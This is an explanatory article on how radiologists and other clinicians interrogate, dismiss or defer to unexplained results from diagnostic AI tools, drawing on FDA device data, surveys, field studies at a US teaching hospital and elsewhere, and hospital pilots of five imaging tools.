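# How professionals question, ignore and work around AI diagnostic tools that do not explain themselves

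## What are opaque diagnostic tools, and how is their use studied?

A diagnostic AI tool is software that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or medical notes, and returns a result relevant to the patient's diagnosis. The tool is opaque if it gives no reason for the result that the user can check. For example, it may circle a spot on a lung scan without indicating why. The radiologist, the doctor who interprets the scan, signs the report whether or not they agree with the circle.

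Some professionals test results that an AI tool does not explain, some ignore them, and some accept them without much thought. Most research on when and why each of these happens has been done in radiology, because most of the tools are there. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 products on the September 2026 list of AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized for sale. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. The FDA authorized 65 such devices in 2018 and 335 in 2025. Almost all the devices on the list (1,553) came through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and needs no new clinical trial.

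Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist who led a study of the same list, attributes radiology's head start to its existing digital images, common file standards and systems for sending scans to the person who reads them. That is plausible, but the announcement of his study, GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), says the data do not test it.

The FDA count is only a rough guide to what clinicians encounter at work. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the list is not exhaustive, and that "radiology" on it refers to the FDA panel that reviewed the device, which other specialists may use. Some products on the list also give no diagnosis. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorts the two countries' listings by function, and it puts software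 that helps to acquire or reconstruct an image in the same category as software that finds a lesion.

Surveys measure actual use more directly. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of radiology departments in the United Kingdom used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and that 58% used it to pick out features on scans. It draws on a census that every clinical director of radiology answered. In the United States, 44% of 491 hospital respondents to a 2022 survey said they used AI imaging tools for clinical purposes, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* gives an American Medical Association figure of 81% for American physicians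 in 2026, but this covers AI of any kind, and the most common uses were summaries of medical research and clinical paperwork.

### What the clinician sees

The oldest form of output is a mark on an image. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which predates the current generation of AI, puts a circle, arrow or box where the software detects something suspicious. FDA guidance describes the software's purpose as directing the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. The radiologist can at least look at the marked place.

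Some tools give only a number, such as a 73% probability that a lung nodule is cancer or a score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of deterioration. The clinician knows how strong the result is but often not which features of the patient produced it.

Other tools change the order in which scans are read. The FDA classifies products that move urgent scans up the queue as *radiological computer-assisted triage and notification software*, and *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* reviews the ones that look for strokes. These tools also affect patients they do not flag, who wait while others go ahead. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarizes a simulation of chest X-ray triage in which the average time to a report on a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the designers added safeguards.

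Outside radiology, opaque diagnostic tools usually take the form of risk alerts, messages that interrupt a nurse or doctor when a patient's record crosses some threshold. The wording of these alerts matters to regulators. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text or images. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency would treat a function that gives only a risk score differently from one that gives a strongly worded instruction to act.

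The newest form is text from a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which can draft a report or answer a question about a case in fluent prose. Mesko found no device on the FDA's list that uses generative AI, but *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces that software for drafting radiology reports has received a status the FDA grants to promising products before it has authorized them. In the European Union, a2z Radiology AI has obtained certification for a product that detects 182 findings on CT scans and supports report drafting. The company states that the physician must still review the whole scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but those reasons are further output from the same model and are not guaranteed to describe the calculation that produced the answer.

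### How developers train and score a tool

Developers train a diagnostic tool on thousands of past cases, each with a label such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The software produces a score for a case, and a training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the software's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error slightly. The program repeats this many times. The labels serve as the correct answers, or ground truth, although they are often the opinions of other experts. After training, someone chooses a threshold, and the tool reports a positive result for every case that scores above it.

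Suppose such a tool reads the scans of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have lung cancer. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it marks as positive. At 90% sensitivity, it marks 9 of the 10 and misses one. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not mark. At 90% specificity, it leaves 891 of the other 990 unmarked and wrongly marks 99, which are false positives. The radiologist therefore sees 108 positive results, of which 9 are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) is about 8%.

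The same software gives a very different impression in a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease.

| | 10 in 1,000 have the disease | 200 in 1,000 have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 9 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 20 |
| False positives | 99 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 69% |

A radiologist who dismisses most marks in the first setting may be responding sensibly to the odds, but doing the same in the clinic would be dangerous.

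Developers often advertise a single figure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Because the AUC covers all possible thresholds, it does not show how many false alarms occur at the threshold in use. In a study of 61 doctors who read 360 prostate scans, also described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, AI assistance raised the doctors' AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. At a standard cut-off, their specificity rose from 46.7% to 50.1%, so even with AI about half of the men without significant cancer received a positive reading.

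Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients a radiologist or tool misses. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, gives a hypothetical example in Knowable Magazine: a tool finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, yet the radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses. This is the case for letting doctors override the tool, that is, make a final decision that goes against its result. The benefit depends on doctors overriding it in the right cases.

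### Why the reasons do not appear

Doctors were used to disagreeing with computers long before neural networks. Hospital record systems have warned of dangerous drug combinations for decades, and Langlotz estimates that physicians override about half of these warnings. Each warning follows a written rule, for instance that taking drug A with drug B can cause bleeding, so the doctor can recall the rule and judge whether it matters for this patient.

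A neural network has no such rule to recall. It consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers (in the first layer, the brightness of pixels), the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is the simple function. A network for medical images may have millions of weights. These need not be secret, and an engineer with the file can print them all and repeat the calculation exactly. But no single weight stands for "irregular edge" or "grew since last year". Whatever corresponds to such a feature is spread over many weights, and each weight affects the scores of many different scans. The network may also rely on something with no medical meaning, such as traces of the type of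 scanner. So even the complete calculation does not give a doctor a reason for the score in terms they could weigh.

Developers have tried to explain scores with heat maps, which colour the areas of the image that influenced the score most. One common method computes how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. A heat map is an explanation in the broad sense of something shown with a result to indicate why it arose, but it shows only where the influential areas are. A highlighted patch at the edge of the lung could reflect a response to a tumour, to the rib that crosses it or to a drainage tube. The highlighted area can also fail to match the disease. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a test on chest X-rays in which some methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16 for this match, where 1 would be perfect. When the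 map highlights the wrong area, the radiologist cannot tell whether it misrepresents the network or the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) look at where in their workflow clinicians encounter the AI and what it displays there. They think this topic has had too little attention, and they treat explanation as one part of it.

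### Not knowing why, and not knowing how well

Complaints about "black boxes" often treat two gaps in the user's knowledge as one. The first, opacity in use, means that the user cannot know, when making a decision, why the tool gave this result for this patient. The second, ignorance of training and testing, means that the user does not know general facts about the tool: whose scans and whose labels went into it, how often it errs, and on which patients.

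Knowing why a tool produced a result is different from knowing when to trust it. A doctor may know exactly why a drug warning appeared but have no idea how often that combination harms anyone. A radiologist may have no access to a network's reasons and still know a great deal about when to doubt it. Nina Kottler, a medical AI executive, gives *Knowable Magazine* the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A radiologist who knows that can look for signs of movement and discount the result without any explanation of it. Without such knowledge, a doctor who disagrees with the tool is left with a worry that Charles Kahn, a radiologist and journal editor, describes in the same article as "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something".

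Better documents and training could reduce much of the ignorance about how these tools are tested, but the evidence suggests that they have not. More than a quarter of physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey, cited by *Knowable Magazine*, had received no training about AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and 12 of them to posted results. Manufacturers may have tested the others for accuracy on stored scans, but a high score on stored scans doesn't show how a tool will perform on a particular hospital's patients. Many generative AI products run on another company's model, and Mondaq notes that even device makers have limited information about that model's design and training data.

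In the United States, a tool's opacity can affect whether the FDA regulates it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that certain decision-support software falls outside the FDA's authority if, among other conditions, it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### How researchers study the tools in use

Most research on imaging AI in hospitals measures how the software performs or how long work takes. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a review of 38 studies, found that 55% analysed performance figures, 26% analysed time stamps and 29% surveyed clinicians. To learn why a radiologist rejected a result, researchers need a field study, which examines people doing their real work.

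Observers who sit beside radiologists can record what the radiologists do, including things nobody would think to mention. Clark (2025), in *Investigations Of Device Use In Radiology Departments*, watched radiologists in Britain's National Health Service use their ordinary equipment and held focus groups with clinicians before and after. His thesis is about digital devices generally, but its argument also applies to AI. A wrong word in a report may have several small causes in the room, and testing the dictation software alone would not reveal them. Such studies tend to cover few sites. One influential field study of diagnostic AI covers three radiology departments, and what happens there may depend on local staffing, local software or a single persuasive department head. Observers also cannot see a judgement that takes half a second and leaves no outward sign.

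Interviews can reveal some of those judgements, but the answers depend on the speaker's memory and self-image. Few doctors will volunteer that they dismiss warnings without reading them. Interviews also record what people hope for. Zając and colleagues combined observation with interviews of 18 radiologists at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that these radiologists imagined AI that would filter out normal X-rays and leave the difficult ones to senior staff. Their answers are good evidence of what they wanted from AI, but only weakly indicate how they would treat it once it arrived.

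Usage logs, the records that software keeps of each click and result, cover far more cases. Antonopoulos, in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, reports on a network of 20 imaging centres where 91% of radiologists had used AI tools and where reports on injury X-rays came 33% faster. The researchers there also ran a survey, which was sensible because logs do not record radiologists' reasons. If a mark is missing from the final report, the radiologist may have studied the spot and rejected it, known about it from an earlier scan, or never looked. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Kottler would have a manager speak to any radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is right 95 times. At least four of the accepted results must be wrong, but the totals do not reveal which ones, or whether the radiologist examined them.

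Controlled experiments can isolate a cause because the researchers decide what the AI displays. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when the researchers made it wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. No hospital could ethically plant such errors in real diagnoses. But participants in an experiment know that no patient depends on them, and nobody telephones to ask for a result. The mix of cases also differs from that in practice. Lee and colleagues gave 30 radiologists and trainees 120 chest X-rays, of which 60 showed malignant nodules. When half of the images contain cancer, most of the AI's marks are correct, so participants don't experience the repeated false alarms that may shape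 how radiologists behave in a screening clinic.

Simulations leave out the people who use the tools, such as a radiologist who finishes the current case before turning to a flagged one, or who doubts the flag. In one simulation, AI triage cut the average delay in reporting critical chest X-ray findings from 11.2 to 2.7 days, a fall of about three-quarters. When a clinic used triage software for blood clots in the lungs, the average delay fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes, about a fifth. The scans and software also differed, so the absence of radiologists from the simulation may not explain the whole gap.

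## What do radiologists do when a tool disagrees and gives no reason?

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists at Urbanside, their name for a teaching hospital in a large American city, handled AI results that came without reasons. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched 40 radiologists in chest, breast and children's imaging for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews, 21 of them short conversations during work. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to students, so the observers could record judgements that usually go unspoken.

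Each department had one AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had published accuracy figures that compared well with those of radiologists, and gave no reasons for their results. In all three departments, radiologists read the images and formed a view before looking at the AI result. Regulators' guidelines called for this order for the lung and breast tools. In *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, a chest radiologist explained that if she switched the marks on early, her eyes went straight to them. The order seems to matter, since an experiment by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues found that the timing of AI advice affected both physicians' accuracy and how well their confidence matched it.

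A radiologist who already has a view will notice at once whether the tool's result matches it. In all three departments, the two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched.

### Lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small spot in the lung that may be an early cancer. A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of cross-sections, in which a nodule appears as a small white circle. Many normal structures look the same, and a single scan can contain hundreds of them. Urbanside's chest radiologists went through the stack several times, first in slices five millimetres thick and then in one-millimetre slices. They followed each suspicious circle through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule stops abruptly. They also changed the contrast of the image, which can show that an apparent nodule is really a vessel.

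The radiologists worried mainly about overlooking a nodule, because the scan poorly shows the parts of the lung behind the ribs. They had less trouble judging whether a nodule they had found was dangerous, because they had fairly explicit criteria, such as a size above five millimetres or growth since an earlier scan. One radiologist relaxed as soon as she found the same three-millimetre nodule, unchanged, on a scan from five years before.

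After this search, the radiologist clicked an icon and the tool drew circles on the scan. It sometimes left out a nodule the radiologist had found, but more often it circled places the radiologist had not picked out. One radiologist asked how the tool could know "that this is a nodule, but this isn't".

The tool gave no reason for circling a spot, but the chest radiologists went back to it anyway. They enlarged it, scrolled back and forth through the surrounding tissue, changed the contrast and opened earlier scans. These were the same steps they used in their own first reading. Lebovitz and colleagues call them *AI interrogation practices*, the ways experts relate an AI result to their own beliefs about the case.

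Radiologists sometimes accepted the tool's findings and sometimes overruled them. The tool circled three spots that one radiologist, called Dr. T in the study, had not flagged. He examined all three, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool unexpectedly circled two spots for a colleague, he recognized them as protruding parts of bones, which can resemble nodules, and overruled it. The researchers found that radiologists who overruled the tool after such a check felt more confident in their reports than before.

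None of these steps showed why the network had drawn the circle. Dr. T found his own reasons to believe two of the results, but the network may have responded to something else entirely. Interrogation therefore does not reduce opacity in use, but it gives the radiologist a way to reach a decision despite it.

The chest radiologists thought this was worth the extra minutes. One who had come from a hospital without such a tool called the tool "mission-critical". When the software failed one afternoon, another messaged the technician, then phoned, and read a different case while she waited. When she learned that the results would not come, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without them.

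### Mammograms

Urbanside's breast radiologists each read the images of more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging under three minutes per patient. Each mammogram there had eight images, with side and overhead views of each breast in both two and three dimensions. Early cancers can be tiny white spots in largely white tissue, and one radiologist compared the search to "looking for a snowball in a snowstorm".

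The radiologists found it even harder to decide what an abnormality was than to spot it. A harmless cyst and a solid mass can look much alike. The radiologists weighed the abnormality's size, edges and density, any change since earlier mammograms, and the patient's symptoms, genes and family history. Colleagues often disagreed, and a radiologist might still doubt her decision after making it.

The breast tool put a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on suspected calcifications (flecks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign where it detected both. As in the chest department, most disagreements arose because the tool marked additional places. One radiologist could not see why it had marked certain flecks when others on the same image looked identical to her.

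But these radiologists glanced at the marked place and dismissed it without questioning the result further, or in one radiologist's phrase "blow so many things off". Similarly, a radiologist who found an area suspicious enough for a biopsy would not cancel it because the tool had left the area unmarked. Some thought the tool was useful for very dense breasts. One said that it detected small calcifications better than she did, but that it also marked all kinds that did not matter.

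When the radiologists quickly dismissed the tool's finding, they often had a reason, for example that it had marked a scar, or a mass already present on a mammogram from two years before. In such cases they had already weighed the evidence during their own reading, so a quick dismissal was not necessarily careless, and a second look might have added little.

In one case, a woman might have been spared a second visit if a radiologist had given weight to the tool's result. The radiologist had worried about a spot on her mammogram, so the woman returned a week later for extra images. Dr. L, who read the new images, checked the old AI result, saw that the tool had marked nothing, and then judged the spot benign. Lebovitz and colleagues observe that additional images often led to a benign verdict, but this is weak evidence for the tool. It would also have marked nothing if it had missed a cancer,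 and the researchers had no long-term health records to distinguish missed cancers from benign spots.

### Bone age

When a child's growth or puberty is late, doctors may order a bone-age assessment to help decide on growth hormone treatment. The radiologist compares a single X-ray of the hand and wrist with an atlas, which has one standard image for each year of age. The closest match gives the bone age, and a table in the atlas shows whether that age is within the normal range for the child.

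Urbanside's pediatric radiologists each did seven or eight of these assessments a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses, and found them easy. One told Lebovitz that a high school education was enough to do them. When the department installed an AI tool for the task in 2018, the radiologists were enthusiastic, because matching pictures seemed a suitable job for a computer. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a case was "normal" or "abnormal" over 95% of the time.

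The tool placed its answer directly in the draft report, as an age in years and months. In about a third of cases, this was close to the radiologist's own figure. In the rest, radiologists became unsure about a task that had seemed easy. Dr. D judged one boy to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put him close to 10. She checked the X-ray and atlas again to find out why, saw nothing new, and kept her figure. She and a colleague debated whether the tool's estimate was based on the wrist bones, to which she gave less weight than to the fingers, but neither knew.

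Reporting age to the month was itself a problem, because the atlas has no image of a hand aged 11 years 8 months for a radiologist to compare with that result. Dr. D said that if someone asked her how she knew the answer was 11 years 8 months, she could not tell them.

The tool could reach 95% agreement in tests and still disagree often at Urbanside because the tests compared the verdict of normal or abnormal, and two readers can differ by a year without leaving the normal range. Lebovitz reports that the radiologists corrected the tool's figure in over 68% of cases, by between one month and two and a half years. One radiologist mentioned a standard deviation of 28 months when he explained why he did not mind an extra two months. A one-month correction is a minor disagreement, so the 68% probably overstates how often the disagreement mattered to a child's treatment.

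The researchers learned from published material on the tool that its algorithm could produce a heat map as an explanation, but Urbanside had not installed this feature. A heat map might have settled the argument about the wrist bones, though it would not have shown how the tool arrived at the eight months.

### Engaged and unengaged use

Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest department's use of its tool *engaged augmentation*, in which radiologists weighed the result against their own view and were willing to change that view. They call the use in the breast and children's departments *unengaged "augmentation"*, in which experts open the result but do not relate it to their own judgement. They put "augmentation" in quotation marks because they doubt that such use augments anything.

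The researchers define unengaged use as either ignoring the tool or accepting its result without thought. In almost all the cases they describe from Urbanside, radiologists ignored the tool. Breast radiologists dismissed its marks, and children's radiologists kept their own figure. The researchers argue that unengaged use is much closer to automation than it appears, which is a fair description of a doctor who signs whatever the tool proposes. But a doctor who ignores the tool decides alone, as she did before the hospital bought it, with one extra click. The Urbanside cases are therefore good evidence of wasted effort and missed second opinions, but little evidence that machines had taken over the diagnosis.

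The 2019 paper also makes the contrast between the departments less sharp. In it, Lebovitz wrote that the tools made chest and breast radiologists pause briefly and feel mild doubt, but rarely led them to make a meaningful change to a diagnosis. Three years later, she and her co-authors wrote that chest radiologists regularly updated their opinions. Both papers quote a chest radiologist, in nearly the same words, saying that the tool once in a while picks up something she had looked at and ignored. In the 2019 version, she first says that she takes its marks "with a grain of salt".

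The papers may differ partly because the later one covers over 1,000 diagnoses and the earlier one just over 500. More chest cases could have revealed a pattern that was not visible at first. Neither paper reports how often chest radiologists changed a diagnosis after seeing the tool's marks, so a reader cannot judge whether "rarely" or "regularly" is more accurate. The difference between chest and breast may be one of degree.

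The two papers also differ on seniority. In 2019, Lebovitz found that some senior radiologists used the lung and breast tools less consistently and less attentively than trainees did. One senior breast radiologist admitted to not always opening the results when in a rush. In the 2022 paper, senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

In the earlier paper, some of the children's radiologists did move towards the tool on bone age. Dr. D, who appears there as Nadia, said that she sometimes adjusted her figure closer to the tool's. Another radiologist had begun to report ages in years and months even when she worked them out herself, which she supposed she had done "since the AI started doing it". She neither quite ignored the tool nor quite accepted its answers, but adopted their form without any way to check whether such precision was justified.

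### Why only the chest radiologists?

The researchers do not settle why one department questioned its tool and the others did not. They suggest that it may depend on whether the tool reduces the expert's uncertainty, how much time pressure the expert is under, and how rich the other evidence is for checking a result. The departments differed on all three.

| | Chest | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
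| Hardest part of the task | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether a spot is malignant | Little difficulty before the tool |
| Evidence to check against | CT slices with adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, records, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and an atlas |
| Time | Heavy workload | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Heavy workload, but only seven or eight assessments a day |
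| What the tool shows | Circle on a place | Symbol on a place | Age in years and months |
| Usual response to disagreement | Re-examine, then overrule, agree or combine | Glance and dismiss | Look again, keep own figure |

Reduced uncertainty fits the pattern best. Chest radiologists worried most about nodules they had not seen, and their tool suggested places to look. Breast radiologists worried most about whether a spot was cancer, and the tool's star on the spot did little to settle that. Bone-age radiologists had little uncertainty to reduce. But this factor is hard to separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain. In all three departments the tool's result made radiologists less certain at first, and the chest radiologists regained their certainty by interrogating it. A radiologist who never looks closely at the marks will not find out that some of them are useful, so engaging little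 with a tool may be a cause of its low value as much as a result.

Time pressure explains what happened in the breast department but not in the other two. The chest radiologists also had heavy workloads and felt pressed to work quickly, yet they spent the extra time. A bone-age assessment is a small part of a children's radiologist's day, and Dr. D took the time to look again. The best evidence that time pressure matters comes from the senior breast radiologist who said they skipped the tool when in a rush. The task, images and software were the same on slow and busy days, so only the hurry differed, but this is one person's account.

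The amount of evidence available explains the behavior of the bone-age radiologists, who could only look again at the same X-ray. It explains the behavior of the breast radiologists less well, because they had eight images, earlier mammograms and a patient record, and used all of these in their own first reading. They could have used this evidence to investigate the tool's marks but seldom did.

The explanation may differ by department, with radiologists short of time in one and short of evidence in another. Comparing the three departments cannot settle this, because they differ in task, tool and images. Years of experience with false marks may also have shaped the breast radiologists' habits. A better test would change one thing at a time, for instance by giving the same breast radiologists the same tool on days with half as many patients.

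The study is evidence against the explanation that some departments just disliked AI. It found no significant differences in attitude between the three departments, and all were open to new technology. The bone-age radiologists had been eager for their tool and still set its answers aside. Opinions of the particular tools differed a great deal, but in the chest and breast departments those opinions came after years of use and could be a result of how people used the tools.

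The study also does not show that interrogating the tool produces better diagnoses. Without patient outcomes, nobody can say whether the two nodules that Dr. T added were dangerous or were harmless spots that led to needless follow-up. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that engaged radiologists who often end up agreeing with the tool may reproduce its errors. They observed that the chest radiologists became more confident, but confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy.

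### Evidence that the software never receives

Radiologists use more than the images on the screen to check a result. Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024), in *Invisible to Machines*, studied two detection tools distributed by a French start-up, one for chest X-rays and one for mammograms. Their fieldwork, over 18 months in 2019 and 2020, included about 20 hours beside three trainee doctors using the chest tool, and video interviews with five radiologists who used the mammography tool.

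In one case, the chest tool labelled an X-ray as tuberculosis because of cavities in the lung. The trainee knew that other diseases can also cause such cavities. He would have suspected tuberculosis in a patient who was coughing and had lived in a region where the disease is common, but this patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes pointed to pneumonia, so he ruled tuberculosis out. In another case, an X-ray showed very large lungs and the tool called it normal. Large lungs can be a sign of emphysema or simply belong to someone tall and thin, so the trainee agreed only after checking the patient's age and build, which the tool did not have.

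The mammography tool had similar trouble with scar tissue, which can look like cancer. It often gave scores of 9 or 10 out of 10 to breasts that had been operated on. The radiologists knew about the operations and corrected the results. They also considered the patient's age, family history and earlier images, and felt whether a lump was soft or hard.

The chest radiologists at Urbanside mostly checked a mark by looking more closely at the images, but in these cases the answer often came from the record or the patient. A heat map would not have helped with the scar, because it would have correctly highlighted the scar without showing that there had been an operation. Some disagreements between radiologist and tool arise because the tool lacks information, and attaching a reason to the result would not remove them.

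Anichini and colleagues also found that some of the breast radiologists dropped their own doubts when the tool marked nothing. One described small asymmetries that would once have led her to order an extra image, but she felt she could skip it when the tool had not marked them. Another was reassured when the tool did not mark a faint opacity. They regarded the tool as more objective than a suspicion they could not quite put into words.

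The Urbanside breast radiologist, by contrast, would not let a missing mark cancel a biopsy. The stakes may explain some of the difference, since an area that calls for a biopsy is more serious than a slight asymmetry. The design of the tool may matter too. The mammography tool in the French study gave scores, and one radiologist preferred this to an earlier product that indicated whether to call the patient back, because a score left the decision to her. The evidence also differs, because the radiologists in the French study described their habits in interviews and nobody observed them at work.

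Still, it shows that breast radiologists can let an unexplained result change what they do without questioning it. How much the absence of a mark should reassure a radiologist depends on how often the tool overlooks the kind of lesion that worried them.

### When the tool is wrong

Whether a radiologist should defer to the tool depends on which of them is right. Nobody at Urbanside could know that, but experimenters can. In *Augmenting medical diagnosis decisions* (2021), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues gave patient cases to 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians, along with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers also used interviews and questionnaires.

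A physician and a tool can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. When only the tool is right, the physician should change the diagnosis, and when only the physician is right, they should keep it. These two cases feel the same to the physician, who notices only a disagreement. When both are right, the advice strengthens a correct diagnosis. The worst combination is when both are wrong, because they may agree and nothing prompts a second look. Chest radiologists at Urbanside moved on quickly, and with some relief, when the tool also found no nodules, so a nodule that both had missed would have gone unnoticed at that point.

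Jussupow and colleagues explain the physicians' choices by *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A physician uses it when she notices that she feels sure without having checked the blood results, and then checks them. They distinguish self-monitoring, in which physicians watch their own reasoning, from system-monitoring, in which physicians assess the AI and its advice. The researchers identified five patterns of decision-making and found that wrong diagnoses often followed a lapse in either kind of monitoring. In these cases, the physicians relied on their beliefs instead of the available data, or searched too superficially for further information.

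This describes more exactly what differed at Urbanside. Dr. D monitored herself. When she kept disagreeing with the bone-age tool, she wondered aloud whether "maybe it's just me", but she had no evidence that could resolve the doubt. Breast radiologists had formed a judgement of their tool over the years and applied it to each new mark, seldom asking whether that mark might be an exception. Dr. T asked both whether he might be wrong and whether the mark might be an exception for each of his three circles.

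The comparison is limited because most of the physicians in the experiments were novices, whereas those at Urbanside were qualified radiologists or senior fellows who had done the same task for years. People who must think aloud may also reflect more than they would at the end of a long shift.

Jussupow and colleagues worry most about physicians following wrong advice, which is rare in Urbanside's cases. They cite earlier research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In another study, physicians reading electrocardiograms were much less accurate with wrong advice than with no help. Urbanside's breast radiologists had largely protected themselves against such errors, but in doing so they also dismissed correct marks.

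## How do experts check the labels and tests behind a tool?

An unexplained mark deserves more attention if the tool that made it is usually right. A radiologist cannot easily judge a tool's accuracy from her own cases, because she seldom learns how they ended, but the hospital can try to measure it before adopting the tool. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows managers at Urbanside as they did this for five tools. From January to November 2019 the researchers, who also studied the three departments there, observed 31 meetings of one to two hours each, held 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles about diagnostic AI.

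The 23 managers were mostly radiologists who also chaired departments, led AI projects or tested vendors' products, and most still read scans every day or week. They chose the five tools for their impressive published results. All five then disappointed them in pilot studies at the hospital.

| Tool and task | Published score | Labels behind the score | Pilot at Urbanside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
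| Brain tumour: outline three regions on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 | Outlines by one of four experts, corrected by a neuroradiologist | Outlines included scalp and missed important parts of the tumour | Went forward |
| Bone age: estimate age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Often differed from Urbanside's radiologists | Went forward |
| Chest triage: move urgent X-rays up the queue | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Four radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience | Fell short of expectations | Went forward |
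| Mammography: mark lesions and score malignancy | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Many errors by the tool and many by the radiologist | In doubt |
| Breast ultrasound: classify a lesion the doctor has marked | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Fell short, and seemed to slow the reading | In doubt |

The brain tumour scores are Dice scores, which measure how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For the bone-age score, an answer counted as a match if it was within 12 months of the experts' figure. The other scores are AUCs.

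### From the score to the labels

The managers first looked at each tool's AUC. Radiologists learn in training to judge any new equipment this way, including scanners. The articles and sales presentations also displayed the AUC prominently, usually beside a lower one for human experts. The mammography tool's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the radiologists in its test, and the ultrasound tool's was about 0.05 higher. One manager said a well-designed study showing that a tool was accurate would make him comfortable with it.

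They then asked who had supplied the correct answers. Nadia, who was assessing the bone-age tool, would have trusted it more if she had known that the labels came from children's radiologists who had done thousands of readings, and less if they came from newly trained college students. The managers searched articles and regulatory filings for the number of labellers, their qualifications and their years of experience. The documented credentials were reassuring, but they did not show which images and records the labellers had when they made their decisions.

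The managers did not look into that until they had tried the tools. Nadia pointed out that developers had tested the bone-age tool only at the hospital where they built it. For each pilot, the managers picked Urbanside experts to provide new labels. Two senior radiologists estimated each bone age separately, and the managers used the average. Two chest radiologists agreed on a diagnosis for each X-ray. One senior neuroradiologist outlined the brain tumours. For the breast tools, most labels were a single radiologist's opinion, with biopsy results or a three-month follow-up where available.

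Lebovitz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that none of the five tools met expectations in the pilots. When the managers projected the brain tumour outlines on a screen, one called them "atrocious". Lebovitz and colleagues describe the pilots in words and give no scores, so a reader cannot tell how far each tool fell below its published figure. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) wrote that several of the tools did extremely poorly, which suggests that others did less badly.

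### What the labellers had not seen

To find out why the tools had performed so badly, the managers compared how experts reach a diagnosis with the information that had gone into the tools. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no clinical information about the patient. The developers of the brain tumour tool had trained it on clean, research-quality scans, unlike the hospital's everyday scans.

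They found the most serious problem in the mammography tool. The radiologists in its test had read each mammogram without the patient's earlier ones, because the developers wanted people and software to have the same information. But radiologists routinely compare new mammograms with old ones, and Lebovitz and colleagues write that the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice.

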